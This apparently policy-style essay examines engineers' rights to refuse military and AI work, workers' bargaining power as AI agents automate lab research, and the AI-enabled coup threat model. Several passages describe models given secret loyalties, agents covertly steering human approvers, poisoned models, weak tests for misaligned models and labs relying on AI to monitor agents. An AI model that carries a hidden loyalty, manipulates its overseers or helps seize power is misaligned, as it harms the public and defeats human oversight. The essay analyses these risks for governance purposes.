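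The physicist Edward Teller, who later championed the hydrogen bomb, refused Szilard's request. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that he would stop working if Szilard convinced him that the moral objections were valid, but added, "I hardly think that I should start protesting". He thought scientists should have no special say in how the bomb was used just because they happened to have worked out how to build it. He believed that responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, and that scientists should press for an end to secrecy so the public could learn the facts.

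Teller's letter illustrates the limit of this argument. The argument supports a right to refuse, because refusing keeps an engineer from taking part, but it doesn't support a veto over her colleagues. One of them may believe just as sincerely that the weapon will save lives, and a veto would protect one engineer's conscience by overriding the other's.

Some technologists think engineers have a responsibility to help the armed forces. In April 2026 Palantir published a 22-point manifesto based on a book that Karp co-wrote. According to Fortune (2026), one of its main arguments is that technology companies owe the United States a "moral debt" because they could not have succeeded without it. Brendan McCord, an AI expert who worked on Project Maven, had earlier urged technology workers protesting against military contracts to reconsider. MIT Technology Review reports that he called for "constructive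 engagement" with the armed forces to avoid bad decisions.

McCord's point challenges premise 2, since an engineer who refuses to work on a targeting system may leave it to less careful people and so contribute to more deaths. That might persuade her to stay on the project, but it doesn't follow that her employer should be able to make her stay. People can have a moral duty, such as giving to charity, that nobody else is entitled to enforce. An army is also unlikely to get careful work from someone who thinks the work is wrong.

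Officials have a practical reason to want unwilling engineers off a project. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worried in March 2026 that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military. An engineer with a right of refusal can decline the work openly and is less tempted to sabotage it in secret.

Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* reports that defence officials also feared Anthropic might question their use of its technology at a critical moment, though Anthropic denied that it would. Lawmakers could address the same worry about individual engineers by requiring those who refuse work to do so before a project starts, or to give enough notice for someone else to take over.

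### The argument from checks on power

1. People who control a powerful technology may use it to do serious wrong, such as spying on political opponents.
2. They will find this harder if they need many people's willing cooperation, because some of those people will refuse or expose the plan.
3. People can withhold their cooperation more safely if they have rights to refuse and to speak out.
4. Many engineers should therefore hold such rights.

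How well this works depends on how the rights are spread. Suppose a project needs 50 engineers, and each person asked decides independently whether to take part. The table compares a company that needs the consent of 50 particular engineers with one that can use any 50 of 80 qualified engineers.

| Chance that each engineer refuses | Chance the project goes ahead if all 50 must agree | Chance it goes ahead if any 50 of 80 will do |
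|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | Almost certain |
| 5% | 8% | Almost certain |
| 50% | Almost none | About 2% |

If all 50 engineers must agree, each has a veto, and even a project that 99% of engineers find acceptable fails about four times in ten. If the company can replace those who refuse, the project fails only when objections are widespread. The argument therefore supports giving many people a right to refuse without giving any of them a veto. It is also a reason not to leave the decision to a small committee of engineers, because a determined executive or government could bribe, threaten or replace them.

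The calculation overstates how reliable the check is. Colleagues influence one another, and managers can choose people they expect to agree. Managers can also divide a task so that nobody sees what it is for.

Disagreements among engineers also matter. In the 1945 poll of Chicago's atomic scientists, even the most popular option, a military demonstration in Japan, won less than half the votes. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) records that 26% preferred an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, 15% wanted the weapon used in whatever way was most effective militarily, 11% wanted a public demonstration but no military use, and 2% wanted to keep the weapon secret and unused. Nobody could have spoken for all the scientists on that question, which is a serious problem for a body that claims to represent all engineers. Such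 disagreement is much less of a problem for individual rights of refusal, which let a project go ahead if only a minority objects.

### The democratic objection

Premise 2 applies to good decisions as well as bad ones. If engineers can obstruct a government that spies on its opponents, they can also obstruct a defence policy that voters chose. In February 2026 Michael told reporters that Congress passes laws, agencies write regulations and everyone else complies. He called it "not democratic" for one company to add its own limits (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026).

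Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, made this objection in more detail. He argued that even an innocuous contract term, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that enforces the term gets a say in those decisions, which Luckey thinks belong to elected leaders. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who sided with Anthropic, summarized Luckey's argument before answering it.

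This is a good argument against giving engineers continuing control over military operations, but a weaker one against letting them decline to take part. Wiblin accepts that the Pentagon could reasonably end a contract and look for a more accommodating supplier, but argues that Luckey confuses two ideas of democracy. Voters should control the army through their representatives, but it doesn't follow that the government should be able to make anyone it chooses work for the army. A state that demands this is less democratic.

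The objection also assumes that an elected body has already decided the matter. Michael appealed to Congress, but on autonomous weapons he pointed to the Pentagon's own regulations, which a later defence secretary could rewrite without asking Congress. Dario Amodei argued in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026) that Congress should set the limits because the technology was outpacing the law. Engineers who object to a use that lawmakers have never debated aren't overruling the legislature, though they may be defying an official.

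Public opinion doesn't clearly favour the officials either. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use AI however it wants. The poll asked about companies, not their staff, and it can't replace a vote in Congress. Altman thinks an elected government should prevail over "unelected private companies", but Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that even he promised not to carry out mass surveillance if it became legal, because he believes it violates the Constitution.

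Engineers are also few and unrepresentative. Karp described them in his letter as "a small group of engineers in an isolated corner of the country". Szilard tried to answer this objection in 1945 by calling the atomic scientists "a sample of the population", and the only part of it that knew enough to form an opinion. But nearly all of them were highly educated, most were men, and several of the most prominent, including Szilard, were refugees from Europe. Engineers at today's frontier labs are much richer than their fellow citizens and live mostly around a few cities.

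Engineers are a small group, which is a strong argument against letting them vote on defence policy. It is not an argument against letting an engineer decline an assignment, because she speaks only for herself. The executives who would otherwise decide are an even smaller group, and Brookings suggests that staff come from a wider range of backgrounds than their leaders.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that a company could sustain such a check. If AI is as powerful as Amodei believes, Thompson argues, no government will let a private company set conditions on its use, and a company that tries should expect the government to attack it. Wiblin replies that this may be a good prediction but doesn't justify the attack. The prediction still matters to engineers, because a right of refusal would bind their employer but wouldn't stop a government from punishing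 the employer for its staff's refusals.

### Staff who block a weapon the legislature approved

Suppose a legislature debates an autonomous drone in public, hears evidence about how often it picks the wrong target, and votes to fund it. An AI lab wins the contract, and most of its engineers object.

The argument from knowledge adds little to the engineers' case, because the lawmakers already have the facts. It would add more if the lab had understated the error rate, but then the engineers would need a right to tell the legislature, which could vote again. The democratic objection is most persuasive here, because a formal staff veto would let the engineers cancel a decision that accountable people had made openly and with good information.

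Each engineer could still refuse to work on the drone. Many countries that conscript soldiers excuse conscientious objectors. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), however, the US Supreme Court ruled that the exemption in the draft law covered only people who opposed all war, so an engineer who objected to one type of weapon would not have qualified. But she asks for much less than a conscript does, because she has no legal duty to build drones and wants only different work from her employer.

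If so many engineers refused that the lab couldn't fulfil the contract, the result would look like a veto, but the government would still have options that a real veto would remove. It could pay more, find another supplier or hire its own engineers, and lawmakers could reconsider given how few people were willing to do the work.

### Staff who force a release

Suppose a lab's 30-member safety team wants to hold back a new model because it sometimes helps users make biological weapons. The other 970 employees want to release the model before a rival overtakes them, and they threaten to resign unless managers agree. Most of them own shares, so they may also expect to profit from the release.

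The argument from knowledge favours the 30 on the safety team, who ran the tests. The other engineers may understand the model well in general, but they don't know more than the safety team about this danger. The argument from responsibility doesn't support the majority either. An engineer can avoid taking part in a harmful release by refusing to work on it, but nobody needs to release a model to avoid taking part in harm.

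A right to refuse or veto can't force a release, but other rights could. If staff voted directly on releases, the safety team would lose by 970 to 30. Ferreras's second chamber couldn't use its veto to order a release, but it could use its share in choosing top managers to press for ones who would approve it. Anyone who wants engineers to hold rights mainly for safety should therefore prefer rights to stop or delay a release over rights to direct the company.

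Holding a model back can also be an abuse of power, for example if executives keep using it privately to gain an advantage over everyone else. Engineers who know about this should be able to report it to a regulator, but they wouldn't need the power to publish the model themselves.

### Staff who reverse a board's decision

OpenAI's employees forced the board to take Altman back in November 2023 using only the ordinary freedom to leave a job. The argument from responsibility supports that freedom, since nobody should have to work for leaders they distrust. It is less clear whether staff should also have a formal right to reverse board decisions like Altman's firing.

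The employees knew from daily experience what Altman was like to work for, but they didn't know most of the board's reasons for distrusting him because the directors had explained little. They had good reason to demand an explanation, but less reason to be sure the board was wrong.

The need for checks on power can be an argument for or against giving engineers these rights. The board was supposed to restrain the chief executive, and by defeating it the staff removed one of the few bodies that could. But the staff were also a check on four directors whom neither they nor shareholders could vote out, and who had made a decision that might have destroyed the company. A large group of employees can protect a powerful person as well as restrain one, so it matters whose power they are checking.

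The four directors outnumbered Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, who held the board's other two seats. A seventh director elected by staff, like the one Brookings describes, could have heard the reasons for dismissing Altman, questioned them and warned that employees might walk out. If the four had still wanted to dismiss him, they would have won by four votes to three.

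## Bargaining power when AI systems do the engineering

OpenAI's staff could bring Sam Altman back in 2023 because the company couldn't run without them. A threat to refuse work, strike or resign depends on the employer needing the work, and AI companies are trying to build systems that can do that work instead.

In May 2026 Lovely argued that AI researchers were near the peak of their power. They can win huge pay packages and influence contracts because companies still need them to train better models. Once AI can do the research, companies will be able to replace their most expensive staff with computer chips. He expected this to happen after 2026, and thought researchers would lose their leverage before everyone else. Some DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable.

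Lovely thinks staff can influence whether managers sign a Pentagon contract, but doubts they can stop companies from automating research, which is what the companies want most. Engineers also face a free-rider problem. Someone who builds a better coding agent gets more done and may earn more, but the agent makes all her colleagues a little easier to replace. Some engineers would prefer to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement on controlling the pace of development.

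### How much of the research AI already does

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what the labs have disclosed. It divides AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it.

| Part of the research | What AI agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Write over 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase | Give directions and combine the results |
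| Reviewing it | Flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week at Anthropic | Read about 50 of those records a week |
| Making decisions | Propose some experiments | Set research priorities and decide whether to train, pause or release a model |

By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that agents completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised them and approved the result. Claude did at least large parts of the work in more than 90% of cases but, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

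OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares how long the company's agents run with how long its research staff work. It reports that the staff's total was higher until June, but that agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August and 5.7 by November. An agent's workday may achieve much less or much more than a person's, so the ratio is a poor guide to who contributes most.

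In October, OpenAI's agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run a finished model for users.

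Agents can also be expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. Over 250 working days, that would be nearly $6m, roughly what a standout researcher earns.

### The bargaining example with AI added

In the earlier example, an engineer's work was worth $10m a year, a rival would pay her $3m and the company's fallback was worth $6m, so it took 400 departures to match a $200m contract. AI could raise or lower that number.

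Suppose AI agents can take over some of the work that a weaker replacement would do badly, which raises the company's fallback from $6m to $6.4m. The surplus from her staying falls to $0.6m (10 − 3 − 6.4). If the two sides split it evenly, her pay falls to $3.3m and her departure costs the company $0.3m, so it would take 667 departures to match the contract. If the fallback reached $7m, there would be no surplus left, so no number of departures would be enough.

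If AI doubles the value of her work to $20m but doesn't improve the company's fallback, the surplus is $11m, her pay rises to $8.5m and her departure costs the company $5.5m. Only 37 engineers would then need to leave.

The second case assumes that AI helps her but not her replacement, which is unlikely if both can use the same agents. If AI doubles her output, the company's fallback, and the rival's offer, her departure costs the company $1m, and 200 people would have to leave for the loss to match the contract.

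| What AI does | Value of her work | Company's fallback | Rival's offer | Her pay | Cost of each departure | Departures that match $200m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10m | $6m | $3m | $3.5m | $0.5m | 400 |
| Helps the company do without her | $10m | $6.4m | $3m | $3.3m | $0.3m | 667 |
| Doubles her output alone | $20m | $6m | $3m | $8.5m | $5.5m | 37 |
| Doubles all three figures | $20m | $12m | $6m | $7m | $1m | 200 |

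Organising 37 people may be no easier than organising 667. With an even split, an engineer who leaves gives up as much as the company loses, so each of the 37 would give up $5.5m a year. They would have more leverage if their output had doubled but their pay hadn't yet caught up. If they were paid $3.5m each, they would give up only $0.5m by leaving, while each departure would cost the company $10.5m, so 20 would be enough.

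### Which engineers gain

The best evidence so far fits the last row of the table for engineers who direct agents well. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The gain came from the assigned model, so a replacement engineer with the same model should benefit too. However, the trial was small, covered a single task, and measured speed rather than the work's value to a company.

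METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the method. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before publication, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

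Engineers who mainly carry out well-specified tasks are probably closer to the second row, because agents can increasingly finish those tasks alone. Falling employment among young software developers also suggests this, though AI may not be the only cause. Researchers who choose promising ideas and notice when a result is wrong are in a better position. But the decisions that people have kept most firmly, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model, mostly belong to executives and safety committees. If agents took over everything else, management would have to approve the agents' work but might need few engineers.

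Engineers' leverage also depends on how much progress comes from their labour rather than from computing power. Anthropic estimated that its staff's productivity gain from AI would need to be about ten times larger to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean staff working about 40 times as fast, and argues that working five times as fast would be enough. If each doubling of speed has the same percentage effect on progress, a walkout that halved the speed of research work would slow progress by about 12% on Anthropic's estimate and 26% on Redwood's. A slowdown of either size would hurt a lab in a close race without stopping its progress.

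### Leverage that rises before it collapses

When agents automate most of a process, the people who do the remaining steps can have a lot of leverage because everything else waits for them. If agents do 90% of the work almost instantly and people do the other 10% at their old speed, the whole process can run at most ten times as fast as before. If agents then take over half of the remaining human work, the limit doubles to 20 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It also gives managers a strong reason to automate the remaining human steps next.

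Labs seem to be at this stage already. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude's working sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If Anthropic's engineers walked out today, many of its roughly 30,000 agents would soon be idle. A training run already under way might continue, since monitoring training runs is among the tasks agents do best.

This suggests that leverage could keep rising for the engineers who remain, then fall suddenly when agents can do the last human steps. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI that develops its own successors without people is neither here yet nor inevitable, but it could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Lovely's 2026 date for the peak may therefore be too early, but engineers who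 wait for an obvious decline before using their leverage may wait too long.

Striking poses a further problem for engineers who worry about safety. Managers could respond by letting agents approve one another's work, which many of the strikers want to prevent. Labs already rely on AI for nearly all monitoring of their agents, so this change might not seem like a big step.

### Needing fewer willing people

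Automation also weakens the argument that engineers can act as a check on power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that someone trying to seize a country has always needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and they might refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would let a small group seize power without them.

They worry most about three possibilities. A head of government or company could openly deploy AI systems that obey only them. Someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty, which it would keep as the army or civil service came to rely on it. Or a few people at a lab could keep its most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and carry out cyberattacks. Engineers could obstruct the last two in particular, since a lab's leaders would normally need some engineers' help to train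 the model or keep it hidden.

Engineers' power to stop a project by refusing to work on it depends heavily on how many of them the project needs. Suppose a company needs 50 willing engineers out of 80, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing. The project will go ahead only about 2% of the time. If AI agents reduce the number needed to five, the company will find enough willing engineers about nine times in ten, even if each has a 90% chance of refusing. A right of refusal would still let the other 75 avoid taking part, but it would hardly protect anyone else from the project's effects.

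The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Managers could probably fill such a company with people who shared their views. Fewer people would witness what the company did, and they might understand less of what its AI agents were doing.

Requiring a person to approve important decisions may not solve this. In a recent trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, people working with AI agents chose an option 86% of the time when their agent had secretly been told to favour it. An engineer could therefore approve a harmful project without realising that someone had steered her towards it.

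### AI models that refuse

If AI replaces the people who might have refused, developers could train the AI to refuse instead. Davidson and his co-authors recommend this, and Anthropic has adopted the idea in its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic explains there that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's help, and that replacing those people with AI could remove an important check. It therefore asks Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

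Under its constitution, Claude has to judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate. It considers whether the person is seeking power through a fair process, such as an election, or through fraud and coercion; whether courts and other institutions can still hold them to account; and whether they are acting openly. Claude may decline to take part, but it should not resist by lying or sabotaging the work. It therefore has something like the right of refusal that DeepMind's union organisers want for themselves.

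A model has some advantages over a human objector. Nobody can threaten its career or offer it shares, and outsiders can test many of its refusals before anyone relies on them. But 1,000 copies of one model are a much weaker check than 1,000 people. If the model has a 10% chance of misjudging a request, its copies will often make the same mistake. Someone can also reword a refused request and try again, or split it into harmless-looking pieces and give each to a different copy. An executive who tried this with employees would risk one of them talking to a colleague or a journalist.

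The biggest weakness of a model's refusal is that the company can retrain the model. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse even Anthropic, but it also wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct or retrain it. This is reasonable, since a model that resisted every change would be dangerous if its values were wrong. But it means the people who control training can remove the refusal, much as Google's managers were able to delete the company's pledge against weapons.

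Governments may also demand models that refuse less often, as the Pentagon did when it asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". The democratic objection to a staff veto also applies to a model trained to refuse a government's lawful orders, because the company has built its own judgement into every copy the government uses. That objection is much weaker when the order is to cancel an election than when it is to choose a military target.

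Model refusal is therefore a poor replacement for engineers who can refuse, but it could work well alongside them. Someone has to check that a new version still declines to help with a coup and that nobody has given it a secret loyalty. This is difficult. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The few engineers who can see how a model was trained may be the only people able to raise the alarm, so they would need protection even if the company no longer needed most of their colleagues.

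### Whether rights would outlast the leverage

Some rights would lose their value when engineers lost the leverage they had used to win them. A right to refuse an assignment is of little use to an engineer whose employer gives the work to AI systems instead. A three-year union contract signed in early 2027 would end in early 2030, almost two years after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. The union would then have to negotiate again, possibly with a company that could survive a long strike.

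Rights that depend on the number of employees could disappear even sooner. Under Germany's thresholds, a lab that shrank from 3,000 people to 400 could lose all its employee directors without anyone changing the law. By contrast, the entrenched votes of Anthropic's co-founders don't depend on whether the company needs their work.

Workers have traded their leverage for lasting protection before. In 1974 New York's newspaper printers let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* automate typesetting in return for guaranteed jobs until they retired. The deal gave them no say in what the newspapers did. The guarantees remained in force after the old machines were gone, but the printers lost the power they had used in 1962–63, when a strike stopped the city's main newspapers for 114 days.

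Dockworkers on the American West Coast made a similar deal in 1960. They accepted new machinery in return for $29m to fund early retirement and guaranteed wages. Shipping containers then greatly reduced the work and left fewer dockworkers, but ports still needed those who remained, so they could still block cargo. In 1984 union members in San Francisco protested against apartheid by refusing for more than a week to unload South African goods.

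AI engineers would be in a position more like the dockworkers' if companies had to keep people in some essential steps. Pistillo and colleagues propose that labs disclose which decisions they reserve for people, such as approving a large training run or weakening the monitoring of agents. Labs would also report how often staff reject deliberately flawed proposals, to show whether human approval is an effective check. Engineers could use their present leverage to ask for a part in those decisions, with the right to see the evidence and report a breach to a regulator. If only company policy required human approval, managers could drop the requirement once agents no longer needed human help. Under a legal requirement, managers would still need someone's signature, but they could choose who signed unless the law specified that too.
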